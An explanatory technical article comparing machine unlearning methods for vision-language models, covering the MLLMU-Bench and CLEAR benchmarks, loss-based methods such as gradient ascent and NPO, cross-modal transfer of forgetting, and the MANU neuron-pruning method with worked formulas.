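# Unlearning in multimodal models by pruning neurons, editing neuron paths or fine-tuning selected weights, compared with loss-based unlearning

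## What unlearning changes in a vision-language model, and what depends on its architecture

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Most of the demand comes from privacy and copyright concerns. Laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data, and the most direct way to comply is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation, and the developer may no longer have the original training data. Unlearning aims for the same result with less computation.

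Unlearning is harder in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, because the same fact about a person can come out in reply to a photo or a name. Researchers have tried two broad approaches. Loss-based unlearning trains the model with a loss (the number that training reduces) that penalises the unwanted answers, without selecting any part of the network. Architecture-dependent unlearning first searches for the neurons, layers or weights that hold the knowledge, a step called localisation, and then removes or retrains only those.

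In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained models on portraits and biographies of several hundred invented people. One of them, Clara Schaefer, is a software engineer in Munich with a parrot called Kiwi. The trained model answers correctly when shown her portrait and asked for her profession. Suppose she asks that the model stop identifying her from photos.

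### From the photo to the answer

The photo first enters a vision encoder, a network that turns it into a series of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the projected image together with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, write the whole path as

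$$X_O = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{V}(X_I)); X_Q)$$

where $X_I$ is the image, $X_Q$ the question, $\mathcal{V}$ the vision encoder, $\mathcal{W}$ the projector, $\mathcal{L}$ the language model and $X_O$ the output.

A question without a photo, such as "Where does Clara Schaefer live?", goes directly to the language model, so editing only the vision encoder cannot change the answer. Editing the language model can change answers to questions with or without a photo. Where the model stores the link between Clara's face and her biography has to be found by experiment, and it depends partly on which components were trained. Huo and colleagues kept the vision encoder trainable when they taught their models about the invented people, so that it could learn some of the recognition.

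The vision encoder and the language model are normally both transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the input. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In its simplest form the block computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$$

where $h$ is the vector arriving at that position and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A neuron is one hidden unit of this block: one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which leads into it, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which leads out. The entries of those matrices are weights, and they stay the same whatever the input. The neuron's activation is the single number that comes out of $\sigma$ for that unit, and it differs from input to input. The block's output is the sum of all the outgoing columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. (Many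 recent language models add a second incoming matrix, which changes the formula a little but leaves the neuron as the same unit.)

Pruning a neuron means setting its weights or its activation to zero, which removes its contribution to the sum. Zeroing the weights changes the stored model, but zeroing the activation while the model runs leaves the stored weights intact, so anyone who holds the model can switch the neuron back on.

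### The forget set, the retain set and the ideal

Every method here divides the training examples into a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge the model should forget, in this case everything about Clara. The retain set holds the examples on which the model should behave as before. The vanilla model is the model trained on both sets, before any unlearning.

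The ideal is the model that would have come out of training on $D_r$ alone. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey, state this ideal in terms of probabilities, because training involves chance. For any set $R$ of possible outcomes (weights and answers together), the probability that retraining lands in $R$ may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that unlearning does, plus $\delta$, and the same must hold with the two swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. In 2024 Liu and colleagues pointed out that the field, and work on generative models especially, lacked methods with certified guarantees. In practice, as Sarwar and colleagues set out, researchers minimise a sum of two terms and then measure the result:

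$$J(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda\,L_r(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_f$ is the forget term, computed on the forget set, and $L_r$ is the retain term, computed on the retain set. The forget term falls as the model loses the forget-set answers, and the retain term rises as the model gets worse on everything else. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The formula doesn't refer to layers or neurons, so architecture becomes relevant only when a method restricts which parts of $\theta$ can change.

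With invented people, researchers can afford to build the ideal model and look at it. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, trained a "gold" model on the retain set only. They scored it with a combined measure from 0 to 1, made from word overlap with the true answer and two measures of how probable the model finds that answer. The vanilla model scored 0.35 on the forget set and the gold model 0.19; on the retain set both scored 0.51. So the target is not zero, since a model that has never met a person can still say plausible things about them. Four of the eleven unlearning methods in the same test did reach 0.00 on the forget set, and all four also scored 0.00 on the retain set. Those models had stopped working. (The combined measure is a harmonic mean, which drops to zero as soon as one component does, so it marks a collapse harshly.)

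### How much a method has to know about the network

Loss-based unlearning depends little on a model's architecture. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to its answers and the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, and any trainable model provides both. The architecture still matters when someone decides whether to change the vision encoder along with the language model.

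A weight mask requires slightly more. MMUnlearner scores each weight by comparing its importance for the forget-set images with its importance for the knowledge to be kept, then changes only the weights whose scores pass a threshold. The scores come from gradients, so they are calculated the same way for weights in the projector and in any layer of the language model. A layer edit such as SLUG, which changes a single layer, requires a list of the model's layers and a way to choose one.

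Methods that prune or edit individual neurons need the most detailed access to a model's internals. MANU, the method of *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), examines activations in the feed-forward layers of the language model and vision encoder. Its code must find every hidden unit in both branches, whose matrices may have different names and shapes. MIP-Editor, from *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), works with neuron paths, which are sequences of neurons selected layer by layer, so it also depends on the order in which the layers are connected.

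Surveys of the field classify unlearning methods differently. Sarwar and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they intervene: the data, training, the architecture, training-free edits, or output generation. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether they change all parameters, those of the vision encoder, a selected subset, or none.

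| Method | What it must reach in the model | Class in Sarwar and colleagues | Class in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based unlearning | Outputs and gradients | Training-time edits | Full-parameter fine-tuning |
| MMUnlearner | A score for every weight | Training-time edits | Selective parameter fine-tuning |
| SLUG | Named layers | Architecture-constrained | Selective parameter fine-tuning |
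| MANU | Feed-forward neurons in both branches | Architecture-constrained | Inference-time intervention |

Some of this is a reasonable difference of emphasis, since using a weight mask is ordinary training with a filter and also selects part of the model. The entry for MANU in the last column is harder to defend. Lin and colleagues describe inference-time intervention as unlearning "without updating any model parameters" and put MIP-Editor in the same class, but MANU sets weights to zero and MIP-Editor fine-tunes the neurons on its paths. Two of the study's three attacks train the unlearned model further to see whether the knowledge returns. MANU and MIP-Editor have no results for them because Lin and colleagues left out the whole inference-time class, reasoning that such attacks need a model with altered weights, although both methods produce one.

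### The two benchmarks

MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, covers 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities with 20,754 questions, half with an image and half in text only. An image generator produced the invented faces, and GPT-4o wrote the biographies, which include salary, medical conditions, parents' jobs and favourite food. The forget set is 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people (25, 50 or 75), and the others form the retain set. A separate test set shows the people to be forgotten in new poses and rewords the questions, to check whether the model still recognises a face after forgetting one particular photo of it. Questions about the celebrities, who are not part of the unlearning, test whether it has damaged what the model already knew about real people.

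Two papers from October 2026, *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* and *SIEVE*, still test on the benchmark.

CLEAR extends TOFU, an older text-only benchmark about 200 invented authors. Dontsov and colleagues gave each author a generated face that fits the age, gender and ethnicity in the biography, then added about 3,700 captioned images of the authors in various scenes to TOFU's 4,000 text questions. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 people. Further tests use 150 celebrity faces and general questions about everyday images. CLEAR comes closest to Clara's request because, in the version that *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses, the task for people in the forget and retain sets is to name the person in the image.

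CLEAR results deserve less weight, however. Huo and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings could make a model score 0% on everything. They suspect this happens because the image generator did not keep each author's face consistent enough across pictures. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports the same sensitivity to learning rate and batch size. Both papers treat their CLEAR scores as supplementary.

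### What the scores measure

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. Liu and colleagues' sample questions for MLLMU-Bench have four options, so chance is 25%. They describe the ideal unlearned model as indistinguishable from random guessing, but a retrained model might do somewhat better than that. One question asks where Hiroshi Yamamoto, born in Kyoto, took his degree, and offers Kyoto University, Harvard, the Technical University of Munich and "None of the above". A model with no memory of him could still make a good guess. For CLEAR, the gold model gives a better reference point than any calculated chance level.

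A vanilla model's score can fall only a short way before it reaches chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model common in this work, scored 51.7% on the people to be forgotten after Liu and colleagues had trained it on their profiles. Huo and colleagues, who trained their own copy, got 45.8% on image questions and 38.4% on text questions, so complete forgetting would lower their image score by about 21 points and their text score by about 13. The samples are also small. The benchmark's totals work out to ten multiple-choice questions per profile, half of them with an image, so a 5% forget set has 125 image questions. One question is worth 0.8 points, and the standard error of a score near 40% is over four points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

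The published MLLMU-Bench scores also probably contain a copying error. In the 5% setting, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B have the same test-set and retain-set accuracies to two decimal places, both for the vanilla models and for two of the unlearning methods. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely.

The usual score for free-form answers is ROUGE-L. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in the true one, divides its length by the length of each answer, and combines the two fractions into one number between 0 and 1. (Some papers use only the fraction of the true answer.) A lower score is read as better forgetting, but ROUGE-L gives every word equal weight, so an answer that reveals the secret can score lower than a false one. Huo and colleagues print several replies to a question whose true answer is "The individual is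 an architect." One model wrote "This person is a architect", which reveals the occupation but shares only two words with the true answer, for a score of 0.40. Another wrote "The individual is a marine biologist", which is false but shares three words and scores about 0.55.

A cloze test gives the model a person's name and a sentence with a missing detail, such as the kind of pet the person owns, and accepts only an exact match. The vanilla LLaVA model correctly filled only 25.8% of the gaps for the people to be forgotten, so there was little to remove. Liu and colleagues also note that unlearned models usually fail to follow the instruction. In one example, the model answered "dogggggg", which they marked as unlearned. A low score on the forget set is therefore evidence of forgetting only if the model still scores well on the retain set.

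### Two goals that conflict

Researchers disagree about what the model should forget. Liu and colleagues want it to forget everything about a person, in both images and text, and treat only the name as public. Dontsov and colleagues also want it to forget both the face and the biography. Huo and colleagues have a narrower goal, which is for the model to stop recognising the person in images but still recognise everything else in them and answer text questions about that person.

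The same fall in accuracy can therefore count as success or damage, depending on the goal. When Huo and colleagues applied gradient ascent, the simplest loss-based method, to LLaVA, accuracy on text questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 38.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on image questions fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%. Under the broader goal, both falls are welcome, though the one on image questions is disappointingly small. Under the narrower goal, the method mostly damaged the text knowledge it should have preserved. Either way, the fall in text accuracy was a side effect, because the unlearning used only image questions. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* also uses only image questions for unlearning.

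The ideal of matching a retrained model favours the broader goal, at least on these benchmarks. The people are invented, so the model learned their biographies from the same profiles as their faces, and a model retrained without those profiles could not answer text questions about them either. The narrower goal fits cases where a language model was trained on text about someone, such as a politician, before it was connected to a vision encoder. Clara's request, as she worded it, covers only the narrower goal, so her salary would still be available to anyone who types her name.

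Other papers study even more selective forgetting. *SIEVE* removes chosen attributes of a person and leaves the others. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 invented profiles. It pairs each image with private facts the model must forget and ordinary questions about the picture that it must still answer.

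## Loss-based unlearning that updates the whole model

Papers on unlearning in vision-language models usually compare their methods with the same four losses: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and negative preference optimisation (NPO). All four come from work on text-only language models. *TOFU* (2024), the text-only benchmark that CLEAR extends, included the first three. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes gradient difference and KL-based losses as widely adopted baselines.

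### The four losses and what they need

Let $x$ stand for an input, such as Clara's portrait with a question about it, and $y$ for the answer in the training data. The model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer the probability $p_\theta(y|x)$. Because the model writes one token at a time, the logarithm of this probability is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

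Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set, so the loss and the update are

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log p_\theta(y|x)], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every step makes the recorded answers less likely. The method needs the forget set and nothing else.

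Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log p_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log p_\theta(y|x)]$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)]\right)$$

Plain gradient difference gives the two parts equal weight, which is not always best. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a variant called NGDiff that kept 40% more of the model's usefulness on TOFU while forgetting roughly as well.

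KL minimisation also protects the retain set, but it compares the model with a frozen copy of the vanilla model, $p_0$, instead of with the correct answers:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log p_\theta(y|x)] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Its gradient at each token position is $-\sum_v p_0(v)\nabla\log p_\theta(v)$, where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The update is therefore the same as for gradient difference, except that the retain part trains the model on all of the vanilla model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

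Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treated the forget-set answers as rejected ones and dropped the preferred half:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a positive hyperparameter. NPO can be used without a retain set, though Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding a retain term.

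| Loss | Forget set | Retain set | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient difference | Yes | Yes | No |
| KL minimisation | Yes | Yes | Vanilla model |
| NPO | Yes | Optional | Reference model |

None of these formulas mentions a layer or a neuron, so the same loss runs on LLaVA and Idefics2. (Representation misdirection, a loss on internal activations, does require choosing a layer.)

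However, loss-based methods often don't update every weight. To save memory, Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added alongside the frozen weight matrices. This still requires choosing which weight matrices get an adapter.

### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of an answer's probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-11}$, even though the model would already almost never give the answer.

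The gradient also grows as the model forgets. The model computes a score for each possible token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the correct token's score is $1-p$. This is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the token and close to 1 when it has forgotten it. Training therefore pushes the score down harder as forgetting proceeds, which damages the model's other answers because the same weights produce them.

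Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved that, in the simple case of logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They saw a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat, a text-only model, on TOFU. When they removed two of its 200 authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got rapidly worse. Stopping at the best step would help, but that step varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

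Gradient difference and KL minimisation add a retain term, but their loss still has no lower bound, because the forget term can fall without limit and eventually outweigh any loss on the retain set. In the TOFU test with two authors, gradient ascent with a retain term also peaked at the sixth step and then declined.

### How NPO slows down

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, because $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is always positive. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

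$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta+1}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the vanilla model as the reference, $r$ starts at 1 and the weight is $2 \cdot 1/(1+1) = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely, $r^\beta = 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.63$ and the weight is about 0.77. At $r = 10^{-10}$, $r^\beta = 0.1$ and the weight is about 0.18.

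The weight falls slowly as $r$ falls, but $r$ itself falls quickly because it compares whole answers. In an answer of 20 tokens, $r$ reaches 0.01 when each token has lost about a fifth of its probability, and $10^{-10}$ when each has lost about two thirds. A larger $\beta$ reduces the weight much earlier. With $\beta = 0.9$, the value that Liu and colleagues used, the weight at $r = 0.01$ is only 0.03. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

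The weight never reaches zero, so the model keeps drifting. In the same logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. On TOFU, they tested whether the unlearned model was statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, perhaps because the term preserved normal sentences while NPO removed the facts in them. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse.

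Papers differ on which model to use as the reference. Zhang and colleagues use the initial model, trained on all the data, and the appendix of *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes the same choice. Liu and colleagues use a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, although one paragraph of their appendix describes the reference model both ways.

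The choice changes when NPO slows down. A model retrained without Clara's data gives her true profession a low probability, so $r$ starts well above 1 and the weight starts between 1 and 2. The weight drops below 1 only after the unlearned model has become less likely than the retrained one to give the answer. Slowing down there is sensible, but a developer who had the retrained model could use it and skip the unlearning.

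### Results on MLLMU-Bench

In October 2024 Liu and colleagues published results for all four losses. They also tried a system prompt that tells the model not to give out personal information, which involves no training at all. These are the multiple-choice accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 5% of the people to forget:

| Method | People to forget | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
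| Vanilla model | 51.7% | 46.1% | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.4% | 39.1% | 45.6% |
| Gradient difference | 43.6% | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| KL minimisation | 46.8% | 38.8% | 45.6% |
| NPO | 45.6% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| System prompt | 46.8% | 43.0% | 51.6% |

None of the four losses lowered accuracy on the forget set even a third of the way from the vanilla model's score to the 25% expected from guessing. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy about as much on the retain set (7.0 points) as on the forget set (7.3 points). KL minimisation lowered it more on the retain set (7.3 points) than on the forget set (4.9 points), and the system prompt matched its forgetting with less damage. NPO did less damage to accuracy on the retain set and the celebrities. The four losses differ by at most 3.2 points on the forget set, which is within sampling error, so it isn't clear from the table which one forgets best.

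Idefics2-8B forgot more. When the forget set contained 10% of the people, gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on that set from 54.5% to 37.8%, and its accuracy on the retain set from 47.5% to 38.2%. NPO lowered forget-set accuracy to 42.9% and retain-set accuracy to 42.4%.

Some of the models' written answers illustrate these falls. After gradient ascent, LLaVA wrongly gave Clara's profession as environmental scientist, which Liu and colleagues counted as unlearned. After gradient difference, it replied with a question that ended in a row of question marks. Errors about people in the retain set were often near misses. For example, one model named the University of British Columbia as the college of someone who only lived in Vancouver.

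### Whether forgetting carries over between images and text

Liu and colleagues also ran each loss both on images with their accompanying text and on text alone. With gradient ascent on LLaVA, training with images caused more forgetting than text-only training on multiple-choice questions about images, but less on multiple-choice questions in text alone. A fact could therefore become harder to retrieve with a photo while remaining easier to retrieve with a name. On free-form answers and cloze tests, text-only training caused more forgetting in both formats, but it also damaged the retain set more and made the model collapse sooner.

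This was early evidence that image training can leave the same facts available in text, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues showed this difference only in charts and said they had not found its cause. Huo and colleagues later saw the reverse in the test described earlier, where gradient ascent on image questions lowered text accuracy more than image accuracy.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested both directions on three models that connect images to language differently. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small projector, InstructBLIP-7B compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS-9B feeds image information into layers throughout the language model. They tried to make the models forget harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, rather than facts about people.

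Their loss combines gradient ascent on harmful answers, ordinary training towards a fixed refusal, and a KL term on harmless data. They applied it through LoRA adapters in the language model only. For the text-to-image direction, they trained on 1,500 harmful text requests and tested on 500 images. For the image-to-text direction, they trained on 1,500 attacks containing images and tested on 72 text questions about the same kinds of harm. The table gives the share of responses without a standard refusal phrase, before and after unlearning.

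| Model | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.6% → 0.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96.6% → 4.4% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 92.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 31.9% |

All three models had almost completely stopped complying with the kind of image attack they were trained on (at most 0.7% of responses lacked a refusal), so their failures on text show that the unlearning did not fully transfer from images to text. However, a missing refusal phrase is a crude sign of harm, because some of LLaVA's answers only repeated the question. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, flagged 13.9% of LLaVA's text answers as unsafe after unlearning, down from 36.1%, but it caught only about half of the answers that human judges considered unsafe.

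The good results for text training should be discounted somewhat. The 500 test images are pictures of written requests, which are much closer to the training data than a photo of a face would be, so they show only that forgetting carries over to text inside an image. Even this didn't hold up well when Balaji and colleagues rendered requests in 11 other styles, such as role play or a foreign language. Between 58% and 69% of responses had no refusal phrase, and LlamaGuard flagged 16% to 39% as unsafe. (The paper describes 90 such images, but the printed percentages fit 104.) The check for side effects was also weak, since the models scored between 3% and 11% on the general text questions before any unlearning.

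Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to how each one connects images to language. That explanation is doubtful for IDEFICS, because its share of text answers without a refusal was 31.9% in one of their experiments and 4.2% in another with the same training setup. LLaVA's share was more stable, at 40.3% and 44.4%.

They also moved the adapters, but training only LLaVA's vision encoder or only its projector did not change its text results, as expected for questions without an image. In another version, they trained only the half of LLaVA's adapted blocks with the most estimated influence on the other modality. LlamaGuard then flagged 1.4% of the text answers instead of 13.9%, but the share without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%.

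This is only indirect evidence for Clara, because teaching a model to refuse a type of request may carry over more easily than removing a profession or a salary. Still, it suggests that anyone who wants to remove a fact from both formats should train and test on both. Balaji and colleagues note that Dontsov and colleagues, who worked with invented people, also found that unlearning on images and text together worked better than unlearning on either alone.

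### Losses made for images

Some newer losses deal with photos more directly and still need no localisation. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents SIU, a method intended to stop a model recognising someone while keeping the facts about them, which is close to what Clara asked for. SIU needs one photo of the person and minimises its loss by ordinary gradient descent, so it trains the model to give a new answer instead of driving the old answer's probability towards zero.

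Their main example is Donald Trump. They first showed the original model 190 private photos of people it could not have seen in training, and it tended to give vague answers or wrong names. They therefore trained it to give a wrong name for Trump's photo, such as "Jacob Campbell". When trained only on the wrong name, the model connected the face to both names, so they added a new description of the person in the photo. They used two more kinds of training example to preserve facts about Trump and the model's other knowledge.

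The loss combines training on these examples with a KL term that keeps the model close to its original self:

$$L_{\text{SIU}} = -\alpha\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t) + \gamma\sum_t m_t\sum_v k_v\,p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

An unmodified KL term would pull the model back towards generating "Donald Trump". SIU avoids this with two masks. $m_t$ is zero at the positions where the new name appears, and $k_v$ is zero for the old name's tokens at every position. The settings were $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.75$.

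After six training steps on a 7B LLaVA model, SIU scored 99% for not recognising Trump in new photos, compared with 36.3% for gradient ascent and 33.0% for gradient ascent with a KL term. The average on general image benchmarks was 60.7 with SIU and 9.0 with gradient ascent. When Li and colleagues removed 20 people, characters and styles at once, both ascent methods only repeated the word "image", which scored 100% for forgetting and zero for general ability. SIU scored 97% for forgetting and gave coherent answers.

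The masks explain only a little of this. SIU still scored 92% without the mask on the new name and 94.3% without the one on the old name, so most of the advantage probably comes from training the model to give replacement answers. Someone has to write suitable ones for each person. In a family photo, the unlearned model also misidentified Melania Trump, but it recognised her when Li and colleagues cropped the picture to show her alone. They call this a positive effect, but it could equally count as damage, since the method should forget only one person.

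Another approach keeps gradient ascent but applies it to fewer tokens. In "The individual is a software engineer", only the last two words reveal anything about Clara, yet plain gradient ascent makes all six less likely. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* gives an example of the result, a model that had become likely to begin an answer with "This am". Token-selective ascent puts a mask in front of each term:

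$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

with $m_t = 1$ for the revealing tokens and 0 for the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, take this selective approach to gradient ascent, and *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization* uses the image to help decide which tokens matter. The mask protects ordinary words from direct pressure, but the remaining terms still have no lower bound. It also selects parts of the answer rather than parts of the network, so the method stays independent of the architecture.

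*AUVIC* (2025) trains a small generator to alter each training photo to emphasise the person or object to be forgotten, and also varies the wording of the questions, so that forgetting doesn't depend on one picture or phrase. Li and Zhang (2026) apply gradient ascent to the target and replace the hand-made retain set with nearby examples, which they create by slightly altering the vectors that represent the target. The model must keep matching a frozen copy of itself on these examples. Their method needs somewhat more access than the four standard losses because it alters image vectors inside the model.

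## Pruning neurons by modality: MANU

In loss-based unlearning, gradients determine which weights change. MANU (Modality-Aware Neuron Unlearning) instead prunes neurons without any training. It measures how each feed-forward neuron responds to data about the people to be forgotten and to data about everyone else, then sets the weights of a few percent of neurons to zero.

### Selective pruning in text-only models

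Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had already used pruning to remove whole skills from text-only models. They gave each neuron $n$ the score

$$S_n = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I(D, n)$ is the neuron's importance for the dataset $D$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their usual measure of importance was the neuron's mean absolute activation, so a neuron that is very active on the forget set and nearly silent on the retain set gets a high score. They zeroed the highest-scoring 2% of the feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated this 50 times. They recalculated because another part of a model sometimes takes over the work of a pruned part.

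Their main test was to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict ordinary text. With OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, they could cut accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on ordinary text by 5%. When they cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. This is discouraging for making models forget individuals, because everyone in MLLMU-Bench has the same kind of profile and the questions about them follow the same pattern.

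Pochinkov and Schoots also compared feed-forward neurons, the only kind MANU prunes, with neurons in the attention layers. For each kind, they recorded the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on ordinary text. In OPT-1.3B the gap was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons, but in Pythia-1.4B the gaps were nearly equal (46.2 and 46.6).

### How MANU scores a neuron

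MANU keeps the ratio of forget-set importance to retain-set importance but defines importance differently. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that a question about a person activates different neurons when it comes with a photo than when it is text alone. If so, unlearning with photos would leave the neurons that text-only questions activate unchanged. MANU therefore looks for neurons that respond differently to the two formats.

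MANU splits the forget set and the retain set into examples with an image and text-only examples. It runs them through the model and records the absolute activation of every feed-forward neuron in both the language model and the vision encoder. These values are $z_{\text{multi}}(d)$ for an example $d$ with an image and $z_{\text{text}}(d)$ for a text-only example. Their means over a dataset are $\bar{Z}_{\text{multi}}$ and $\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}$.

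MANU then calculates four scores for each neuron. Absolute importance compares the two means:

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar{Z}_{\text{multi}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{text}}|}{\bar{Z}_{\text{multi}} + \bar{Z}_{\text{text}} + \epsilon}$$

Frequency importance compares how often the neuron is active. $N_{\text{multi}}$ and $N_{\text{text}}$ are the numbers of examples on which its absolute activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

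$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{|N_{\text{multi}} - N_{\text{text}}|}{N_{\text{multi}} + N_{\text{text}} + \epsilon}$$

Variance importance measures how much the activation varies from example to example within each format. The reasoning is that a neuron with a constant output carries little information:

$$I_{\text{var}} = \sqrt{V_{\text{multi}} + V_{\text{text}}}$$

where $V_{\text{multi}}$ and $V_{\text{text}}$ are the two variances. Root-mean-square importance compares the sums of squared activations, $E_{\text{multi}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$, so it gives more weight to strong responses:

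$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{|E_{\text{multi}} - E_{\text{text}}|}{E_{\text{multi}} + E_{\text{text}} + \epsilon}}$$

A neuron's importance, $I(D, n)$, is the sum of its four scores. The MANU paper describes the sum as weighted, but the formula gives all four equal weight. MANU divides each neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set and ranks all the neurons by this ratio. It then sets the weights of the top $\alpha\%$ to zero, with $\alpha = 2$ in the main results. LLaVA-1.5-7B has roughly 450,000 feed-forward neurons in its two branches, so 2% is about 9,000.

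### Two neurons worked by hand

Suppose neuron A has a mean activation of 0.8 on forget-set examples with an image and 0.2 on those in text only. Its absolute importance is

$$\frac{|0.8 - 0.2|}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.6$$

Neuron B has a mean activation of 0.9 in both formats, so its absolute importance is $0/1.8 = 0$, however much it matters to the forget set.

The frequency and root-mean-square scores also measure a difference between formats, so they don't give neuron B a higher score. Suppose, for simplicity, that each neuron's activation is the same on every example of a format and there are equally many examples of each. Neuron B then scores zero on all four measures. Neuron A's root-mean-square score is $\sqrt{(0.64 - 0.04)/(0.64 + 0.04)} \approx 0.94$, which largely repeats its absolute score. Its frequency score depends entirely on the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the neuron counts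 as active on every example and scores 0, but with $\tau = 0.5$, it counts as active only on images and scores 1.

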